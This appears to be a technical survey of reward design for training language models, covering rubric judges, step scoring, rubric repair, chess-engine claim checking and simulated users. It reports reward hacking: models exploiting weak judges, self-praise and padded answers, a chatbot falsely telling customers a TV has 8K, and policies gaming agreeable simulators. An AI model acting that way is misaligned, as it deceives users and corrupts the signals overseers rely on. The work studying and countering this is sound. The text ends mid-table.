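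The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks the criteria that apply to each step. The training program combines the marks into a step score and compares it with the scores of other steps taken in a similar situation. The advantage of a step is then

A_step = A_outcome + 0.05 × A_process

A_outcome depends on whether the final answer is right, and every step in a rollout gets the same value. A_process is higher when the step meets more criteria than its alternatives. Suppose a correct rollout has an outcome advantage of +1, and two of its steps have process advantages of +1.5 and −1.5. Their total advantages are 1.075 and 0.925. Training makes both steps more likely, but reinforces the better one slightly more.

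Even this small adjustment improved the answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Training reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, with search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Outcome only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome plus one process score per rollout | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome plus a process score per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

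Adding one process score for the whole rollout hardly helped, so most of the benefit seems to come from scoring the steps separately. The larger model improved most on medical calculations, from 39.0% with the outcome reward alone to 56.5% with step scores. It did slightly worse with step scores on one of the seven benchmarks.

Scores on the criteria also rose. The larger model's score went from 26.1 to 48.5 for appraising evidence and from 9.0 to 19.1 for reviewing the decision. These gains are weaker evidence than the gains in accuracy, because the model trained on the same criteria and may have learned what scores well with the judge. The paper's title uses "faithful" for reasoning that the evidence supports, which is closer to soundness. None of the criteria tests whether the answer depended on the written reasoning.

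### How training exploits a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising rubric score comes from a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on medical and science questions. In each field, two runs differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in the other. For evaluation only, they assembled a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

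| Training judge | Agreement with the panel's majority (medicine / science) | Wrongly credited criteria (medicine / science) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 10.3% / 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 4.8% / 5.5% |

These error rates come from the model's responses before training. An average error rate of 10% may look tolerable, but training makes the credited mistakes more common. To track this, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 updates apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

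exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 2, the rate is 2/6, or 33%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as legitimate if even one panel judge agrees with it.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the model's new reward came from criteria that no panel judge thought it had met. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on medicine with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

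The panel consists of models, so it could share some of the training judges' blind spots. On separate responses labeled by medical and science experts, its members had F1 scores of 79 to 81%, compared with about 80% for the strong training judge and 74 to 76% for the weak one. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that uses criteria written by physicians, although a model graded that too. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the exact figures could vary between runs.

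They also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake, using a model to describe each one. The examples here are from lending:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36%).** A criterion requires the note to state the debts and compare them with the lender's limit. The note only states the debts, but the judge marks the criterion as met.
- **Treating implied content as stated (35%).** A criterion requires the note to explain why a short job history matters. The note mentions the job history without explaining it, and the judge fills in the reason.
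- **Imprecise matching (29%).** A criterion requires the note to mention one late payment. The note discusses credit history in general, and the judge accepts this as close enough.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Splitting compound criteria into single ones should remove some mistakes of the first kind, which is a practical reason for the rule that each criterion check only one thing.

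Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so the researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten responses to each question. They then calculated how likely the model was to write the same responses without the rubric:

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

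If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, Δ is −0.5. If Δ later rises to −0.2, the model has come closer to writing on its own what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The two peaked within 100 updates of each other, while the weak judge's reward was still rising near the end of training. A lender could use the peak in Δ to decide when to stop training.

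### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of the questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

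| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the model met for required content rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for avoiding unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

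It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. A more accurate judge doesn't solve this, because the rubric has no penalty for a false claim that its writer didn't anticipate. In lending, a model could score well by mentioning every required fact, even if its answer also included two pages of reassurance and an invented savings account.

The judges without a rubric were told to score conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Some of their preference for the untrained model may therefore come from these instructions. The growth in length and incorrect claims also suggests a decline, but it doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused it. Training on rubrics that give more weight to errors would test this directly.

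### Biases that training finds first

A judge may also reward features unrelated to the criteria, such as the known biases toward long answers, flattery and responses that make claims about their own quality. In a 2025 test based on the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal board for public procurement, a model grader gave too much weight to style. The models in that test are now old, but training experiments still use judges of similar strength because they are cheap.

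In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody can observe an answer's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

To study the bias separately, they added one themselves. A first judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second judge checked for one particular feature. The reward was

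reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A response with a rubric score of 0.5 that praises itself would then get 1.0 and beat an honest response with a score of 0.9.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench). On each, they tested four features: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus for the feature. They counted exploitation as starting when the bonus was clearly raising rewards and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

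They then looked at the first 60 updates, before any exploitation, and compared how often the feature appeared in good and bad responses. The comparison is an *odds ratio*:

OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the share of good responses with the feature, and q is the share of bad responses with it. If 20% of good responses and 10% of bad ones contain a certain word, the odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.11, or about 2.25. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses than in bad ones.

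| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the model exploited features sooner when they had a higher odds ratio. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good work, rewards for that work also make the feature more common. The model then produces it often enough for the bonus to affect training. Self-praise appeared more often in bad responses, so rewards for good answers initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

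Exploitation seemed to spread more slowly afterwards when the feature was harder to produce. When asked, the untrained model could produce the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the fixed format only 66% of the time. The format spread much more slowly than the others.

A bias that takes longer to exploit can be just as harmful. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. After training with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, the lowest of the group.

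For lending, this suggests checking whether the judge over-rewards phrases that good notes already contain. If a judge gives too much credit for "stable employment", careful notes about low-risk applicants will contain the phrase anyway, but training could also add it to notes about applicants who have just changed jobs. A reviewer who reads only one note from late in training may not notice anything odd.

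Comparing notes from different points in training makes such a change easier to see. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late outputs and then narrows down when a shortcut appeared. Without access to the hidden bonus, the best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of when the exploitation began was off by an average of 20 updates. Monitors that examined each training step on its own missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

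### Remedies

A stronger judge gives fewer wrong marks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it also reduced the loss of overall quality, as rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But it doesn't supply criteria that the rubric lacks, and it costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge only for occasional checks because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as their training judge.

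Their own remedy is for policies that learn shortcuts to a fixed list of criteria. If every rubric rewards good organization, a model can open all its answers with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. At each update, *rubric dropout* therefore removes a random part of the rubric, often 30 or 50% of the criteria, and calculates the reward from the rest:

R = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k

Here m_k is 1 if criterion k remains and 0 if it drops out, and s_k is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. All rollouts for the same question share the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion no longer raises the score at every update, while an answer that meets many criteria still scores well.

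Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions and tested them on other benchmarks, using the stronger judge. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Best score | Average, updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

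Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. A developer who could stop training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout, but finding the peak requires a better judge or a warning sign such as Δ. Exploitation also remained common. Late in training, the weaker judge's scores for the medical model exceeded the stronger judge's by 38 points with dropout and 40 points without it.

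Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria check the same thing and each drops out independently half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Dropping them together raises that to half and gave better results in both fields at every model size. Removing 60% of the criteria was too much in medicine, where the average fell slightly below the full rubric's. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the rollouts differed most did worse, at 27.0 compared with 28.2 for the full rubric. The researchers suspect that the weighting concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

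Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. For missing or vague criteria, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have models attack and repair the rubric before training begins:

1. An attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that it gets full marks, and a second judge confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the response loses points.
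4. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the defect and that the other valid ones survive.

The models repeat this for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. In one example, the rubric asks for the capital of France, and the attacker answers "Paris, in Asia." The repaired rubric also checks the location. An attacker of the three-criterion loan rubric might write the note that reports payments at 60% of pay and recommends approval. The repair would add a check that the recommendation follows from the payment figure.

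Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. The better response scored higher under the repaired rubrics 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria per rubric hardly grew, so the gain came mainly from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad response, accuracy was 71.7%, perhaps because some of the imagined defects led to criteria that penalized good answers.

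Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. They also led in every comparison that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the models were not simply writing longer answers. This is only indirect evidence against reward hacking, because the researchers did not measure exploitation during training. The repair also depends on the second judge detecting the defect. If that judge misses that a loan note leaves out half the debts, the rubric will keep the same gap.

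Mahmoud and colleagues suggest addressing the loss of accuracy and brevity by changing the balance of weights or adding criteria aimed at specific faults, but they did not test either. Adding such criteria is easier in lending, because the applicant's file limits what a note can truthfully claim. One negative criterion, "states a figure that does not match the file", would cover many errors that the rubric writer didn't foresee, and a program could do part of the checking. The criterion would still miss cases where the model cites a correct figure in the note but ignores it in its decision.

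## Simulated environments and simulated people as sources of feedback

A rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of, and a judge can misread the note it is scoring. A simulation can avoid some of these problems by computing the answer. Developers use simulations to check claims inside the reasoning, show an evaluator what would follow from a decision, and replace the person who gives the feedback.

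### Checking claims with a chess engine

Chess programs can check almost any statement about a position, which makes the game a convenient place to study reasoning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained two language models with 8 billion parameters to find the best move and explain it. Their method, *verifiable process supervision*, has four steps:

1. The model learns a fixed format by imitating 10,000 analyses built from the data of a chess engine, Stockfish. Each analysis discusses three candidate moves. For each move it states, among other things, whether the move captures a piece, how likely it is to win and how play would continue.
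2. During training, a program finds each claim by its place in the format, so no judge has to interpret the text.
3. The program compares each claim with the engine's result and scores it from 0 to 1.
4. The optimiser uses a reward that combines these scores with the quality of the chosen move.

reward = format + move quality + λ × Σ w_k r_k

Here r_k is the score for claims of type k, the weights w_k add up to 1, and λ was 1 in the experiments. The model's stated win rate for a move gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure. Beyond that, credit falls linearly to zero at 10 points. If the stated win rate is 87% and the engine's figure is 82%, the claim scores 1 − (5 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1) = 0.51. A missing claim scores 0. The program also checks whether the final move is the one with the highest stated win rate.

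The weights shift during training towards the claims that the model gets wrong most often:

w_k is proportional to exp((1 − μ_k) / T)

where μ_k is the model's recent average score on claims of type k. If the averages for two types are 0.95 and 0.05 and T is 1, their weights are 0.29 and 0.71. In the experiment, the model quickly learned to tell when a move gives check, and the weight of that claim fell from 0.14 to the minimum of 0.05. The weight for predicting how play would continue, the hardest task, rose to 0.24.

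| Model and training | Found the best move | Average error in win rate (points) | Chose the move its own analysis favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| Qwen, outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen, claims checked | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| Llama, outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| Llama, claims checked | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

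Compared with imitation alone, outcome training raised the error in win rates by 46% for Qwen and 112% for Llama. Checking the claims lowered the error by 30% for Qwen and 17% for Llama, without making the moves less accurate. After outcome training, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in almost 70% of positions.

Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. Bad estimates alone would be unlikely to produce the Llama model's average error of 73 points, so it had probably stopped stating many of its win rates. The results for captures are easier to interpret, because the model only has to read the board. Qwen described captures correctly 40% of the time after imitation training, 22% after outcome training and 62% after training in which its claims were checked. Misreading a capture is probably the closest chess equivalent to overlooking half of an applicant's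 debts.

The researchers found the same pattern on GSM8K's grade-school problems. A much smaller Qwen model reached 76% accuracy with either reward. However, when a program checked the model's arithmetic claims, 66% were correct after training with the outcome reward, compared with 91% after training with the other reward from the same starting point.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the engine with a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored each chess analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Those scores became the process reward. Two other judges then rated the resulting model's analyses at 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for analyses from the model trained with the engine. The judge-trained model's analyses often read like thinking out loud, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini wrongly rewarded this as careful reasoning.

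Even the engine can't show that the analysis led to the move. A model could choose a move first and then give it the highest win rate. The engine would penalize that win rate as false if the move were bad, but not if it were good.

In lending, a program could check "her debt payments are €2,400 a month" against the file and recalculate the share of her pay that goes to debt. If a written eligibility rule can run as a program, that program could check the conclusion too. The risk of default is harder to check. The natural substitute for Stockfish is a statistical model of past loans, which has no data on how refused applicants would have repaid. Stockfish is also far stronger at chess than the models it was correcting, whereas a lender's risk model could be wrong and penalize a correct estimate.

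### Step labels from planning problems

A program can also produce labels in advance, for training a process reward model. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, took them from planning problems, in which a solver looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. One example is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Because a planning program can find a shortest solution from any state, it can place each action in one of five categories:

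| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules of the puzzle | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the solver back to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

Pushing a Sokoban box into the wrong corner, for example, is labeled 0.25, because the player can never pull it out. Pisano and Navigli used templates to turn the actions into English sentences and obtained about 985,000 labeled steps from 14,700 problems. These labels don't depend on a labeler's attention or on whether a few sampled continuations succeed.

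They added this data to existing training sets and measured how well the reward models found the first error in a solution. The F1 scores balance finding errors against accepting correct solutions.

| Existing training data | Mathematics, before → after | Other subjects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels (Qwen) | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Human labels (Llama) | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
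| Labels from sampled continuations | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| Large private dataset | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

Scores in the other subjects, which include medicine, physics and logic, improved in every case but remained low, so none of these models would reliably score clinical or lending decisions. In a sample of 100 cases, the models trained on planning data were better at noticing invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints. Pisano and Navigli suggest that this comes from practice in checking whether an action's preconditions hold.

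A lender could describe its own procedure in the same way. If approval requires verified income, a trace that approves the loan before verifying the income contains a forbidden action and gets 0 for that step. But the labels also reward efficiency, which is less appropriate in lending, because checking a payslip twice isn't a mistake even though no shortest solution includes it.

### Rewarding the questions asked before a decision

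Often the file is incomplete at the start, and the model has to decide what to ask before it decides the case. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built simulated patients to study this. In one task, a patient has chest or abdominal pain, a hidden level of risk, and 18 findings that are each present or absent. The model asks about one finding at a time, a program looks up the answer, and the model eventually chooses one of five actions. The outcome reward is

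R = U − 0.03 × n

where U is the value of the action given the patient's true risk, and n is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 scores 0.81 after three questions. Because the designers set all the probabilities, they could calculate the best possible policy, which asks about 3.9 questions per patient.

A medical model with 4 billion parameters asked an average of 2.5 questions before training with this reward and 1.8 after. For one high-risk patient, the best policy asks four questions and starts emergency treatment, which scores 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which scored 0.17.

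Murphy and Saenz then added credit for reducing uncertainty about the patient's risk:

R = U − 0.03 × n + λ × Σ (H before the question − H after it)

H is the entropy of the probabilities of the risk levels, calculated here with natural logarithms. Suppose there are only two levels, and an answer lowers the probability of an emergency from 50% to 10%. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With λ at 0.2, the reward for the question is 0.07, which is more than the 0.03 penalty for asking it. A repeated question gets no reward and still gets the 0.03 penalty.

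The credits add up to the total fall in uncertainty between the first question and the last, so they don't test whether the model made any particular check, such as ordering an electrocardiogram. An alarming answer can reduce the reward. If it raises the probability of an emergency from 10% to 50%, the model loses 0.07, although the question was worth asking. Gains offset these losses over many patients, because an answer can't increase uncertainty on average.

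| | Average score | Moderate-risk patients with a near-best attempt | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward plus credit for questions | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |

These scores leave out the extra credit, so the improvement is in the original task. The results after training are averages over three runs. The middle column counts patients for whom at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible score. The average scores of the runs overlapped, so the gain for moderate-risk patients is the more convincing result. The test set had only two high-risk patients, too few to say much about emergencies.

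The size of λ matters too. In a second task, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, the best policy asked about 2.8 questions. The model asked 1.4 with no extra credit, 2.7 with λ at 0.1, and 4.1 with λ at 0.2. With λ at 0.1 it asked about the right number, but its average score was no better than with the outcome reward alone. In a third task, reviewing prescription refill requests, the model had first learned a careful procedure by imitation. Training with either reward then reduced the number of questions, and the average score for seven high-risk patients fell from 0.20 to 0.03 with the outcome reward and to 0.04 with the extra credit.

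Murphy and Saenz suggest two alternatives that they have not tested. One would reward a question according to how likely it is to change the decision, and the other would require specific evidence. The second would be fairly easy to try in lending, where a program could check the log to confirm that the model had looked up the applicant's income, debts and credit record before deciding.

### Showing an evaluator what would follow

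All of these methods need a program that can supply the right answer to each step. A simulation can also help an evaluator judge a whole piece of advice by showing what happens to the person who follows it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *hindsight simulation*.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which television has 8K resolution. If she rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, she can rate only what she expects to happen. Liang and colleagues call this the *foresight value*:

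foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K". EU(s) is the expected utility of her choice in that state, and b(s) is the probability she gives to the state after talking to the chatbot. The *hindsight value* replaces her belief with the probabilities P(s) from a simulator:

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s)

Immediate feedback rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes because its words can change b(s). The developer can keep those words from changing P(s) by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that the simulator's forecast is independent of the conversation. The chatbot's words still influence what she buys, as advice should.

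In the shopping task, the customer's utility is

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product without the feature she requires
- the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price she pays, if she buys a suitable one

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. An honest chatbot tells the customer so, and she leaves. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest television has 8K, and she buys it, 90% sure that the claim is true.

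| | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| False claim, buys the television | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80 | −1 |

Immediate feedback favors the false claim by 0.80, while feedback after the simulated purchase favors the honest answer by 1.

### What happened in the shopping task

A program generated products in ten categories and gave each customer three options, with prices and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It decided what to buy and then judged which of two shops' chatbots was more satisfactory. In one version it made this judgment immediately, and in the other it was first told whether the purchase met its requirement.

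A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate verdicts received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. Training on verdicts given in hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. With a weaker simulator, built from the chatbot's own model, utility was still 0.12. This fits the theory that the simulator can be somewhat inaccurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence its errors.

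In one test case, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K. Option A had 8K for $1,860, and option C had it for $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its description did not state the resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it, which gives a utility of −1 if B lacks 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, for a utility of 1,438 / 1,438 = 1. Buying A would have given 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

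Liang and colleagues then showed answers from two trained 8-billion-parameter chatbots to 200 people, who each made one purchase decision.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

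People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one chatbot was much worse for them. A reward model trained on those ratings would have had almost no signal for telling the two apart.

The customers in the hindsight training learned only about the product they had bought, which left room for another kind of deception. In one case, a customer required adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot said that only the $950 one had them. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable. The utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but the customer could not learn from the simulated outcome that there was a cheaper choice. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which customers learn the facts about every option. For a loan, the equivalent would be to simulate what happens after a refusal as well as after an approval.

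The simulation also has to run for long enough. If later consequences count for less by a factor γ per step, the part after step N can change the difference in utility between two ways of advising by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. With monthly steps, γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 2.5 after one year and 0.2 after three. A simulation that stops after a year would make a loan that defaults in month 18 look like a success.

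Evaluators are advised to rate reasoning before learning the result because an outcome that depends on luck can bias their ratings. Luck plays no part in the shopping task, where a television either has 8K or lacks it. With loans, an evaluator who saw a single simulated default would be open to the same outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured, but the simulation can be repeated to average out luck. At a default risk of 8%, 100 simulated runs of the loan in the opening example give an average profit of €624, with a standard error of €195. At 30%, they give an average loss of €960, with a standard error of €330. An evaluator who sees these averages can tell the two approvals apart quite reliably if the designer chose realistic risks.

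Hindsight simulation scores advice by its consequences, so it removes the reward for talking someone into a bad choice. But it doesn't grade the reasoning behind the advice, so a chatbot that recommends the right television for an invented reason still gets full utility. A developer who wants sound reasons would have to combine hindsight simulation with checks on the chatbot's claims.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

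A language model played the customers in the hindsight training, so the method depends partly on how well the model imitates people. Liang and colleagues compared it with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The model's preference between shops matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. But choosing between two shops to meet a stated requirement is a fairly simple task.

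Simulated people did much worse at matching people's decisions about whether to rely on an AI system's answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an earlier study in which people saw the beginning of an answer and chose whether to accept it or look the answer up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the answers expressed three levels of certainty. When an answer about college mathematics sounded certain, people relied on it 90% of the time. In one of the tests, Qwen2.5-7B relied on it 5% of the time and Phi-3.5-mini 95%. When the answer sounded uncertain, people's rate fell to 15%, but Phi-3.5-mini's fell only to 83%.

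In a second test with larger models, Mistral Small came closest, but its rates were wrong by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its errors on the differences between subjects averaged 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would have given an average error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give 3.5. All the tested models are open and fairly old, so a current one might do better. Still, a developer can't yet assume that a simulated loan officer will correctly predict whether a real one would accept a confident note.

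A simulated person can also fail to follow its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested seven models in the role of a customer contacting a company's AI agent. Each of the 375 tasks gave the simulated customer a goal, some private information and rules such as waiting to be asked before giving details. The agent was always GPT-5.5. A judge checked the customer against four to eight criteria per task, and a single failure counted as a breach.

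In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had committed a breach. This measure is strict because failing any one criterion counts as a breach. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a failure rate of about 5% on each would be enough to produce this result if the failures were independent. Some breaches were serious, however. One customer said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did. Another opened the conversation with its name and phone number, which the agent was supposed to ask for.

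The agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80% depending on the simulated customer. The customers' most common breach, giving information too early, occurred 480 times and lowered the success rate by about 4 points, while abandoning or changing the goal occurred 134 times and lowered it by about 52. A developer who looks only at success rates would miss the most common problem. In successful conversations, customers who gave away too much led the agent to make about one fewer tool call, such as looking up an account.

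Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent with these customers, but doing so would probably leave it unprepared for real ones. For example, if simulated applicants always begin by listing all their debts, a lending model earns full reward without ever asking about debts. It will then do badly with a real applicant who mentions only half of them. Murphy and Saenz's simulated patients avoid this problem because a program reveals only the finding that the model asks about.

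The judge also missed some breaches. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated customer failed to take an action that the task required, and the judge still passed 23 of these on every criterion. A simulated customer that follows all its instructions may still behave unlike a real one, because the test measures only how well it follows its role.

### How a policy learns a simulator's quirks

Training makes these errors worse when the policy can benefit from them. Language models that simulate users tend to be agreeable. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such simulators often accept wrong answers or reveal the right answer too early. A policy then gets rewarded for mistakes that a real person would reject.

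Suppose a lending model has to record an applicant's debts. It gets 1 point if she confirms its figure, and loses 0.10 points if it first asks her for a full list. If it guesses from her profile, its figure is right half the time. If it asks for the list, its figure is right 90% of the time. Applicants always confirm a correct figure, but real applicants also confirm 20% of wrong figures, and simulated ones confirm 90%.

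| | Average reward, simulated applicants | Average reward, real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses and asks for confirmation | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Asks for the full list | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Training with the simulated applicants favors guessing, even though asking works much better with real applicants. The reward looks excellent throughout, so the developer has no reason to suspect a problem.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues prove a limit on how far the total reward in simulation can differ from the total reward with real people:

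gap ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) × δ_i for i = 0 to H − 1

H is the number of turns, and R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, in one turn. δ_i measures how differently the simulator and a real person respond at turn i. It is the sum of the differences between their probabilities of giving each possible reply. If a simulated applicant accepts a figure 95% of the time and a real one 90%, δ is 0.05 for accepting plus 0.05 for not accepting, or 0.10. With R_max at 1 and the same δ at every turn, the limit is 1.5 for five turns and 5.5 for ten. Doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the limit because an early difference affects every later turn. This is a worst case, and the real gap may be much smaller.

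### Calibration to real people

The usual remedy is to fine-tune the simulator on conversations with real people, so it learns how they phrase requests, object and change their minds. Wang, Yuan and colleagues did this before training their policy and report further gains on several dialogue tasks.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on real people. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written to chatbots. In both cases, two judges, which were given the simulated user's goal, provided the reward.

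In a study, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time (margin of error 4.2 points). The training had no detectable benefit for them, although the assistant's scores with the simulator used to train it had risen. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (margin of error 3.8 points). Suh and colleagues think role-playing models respond too predictably, so the assistant is trained on a narrow range of conversations.

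They also compared other simulators with judges on WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots:

| Simulated user during training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
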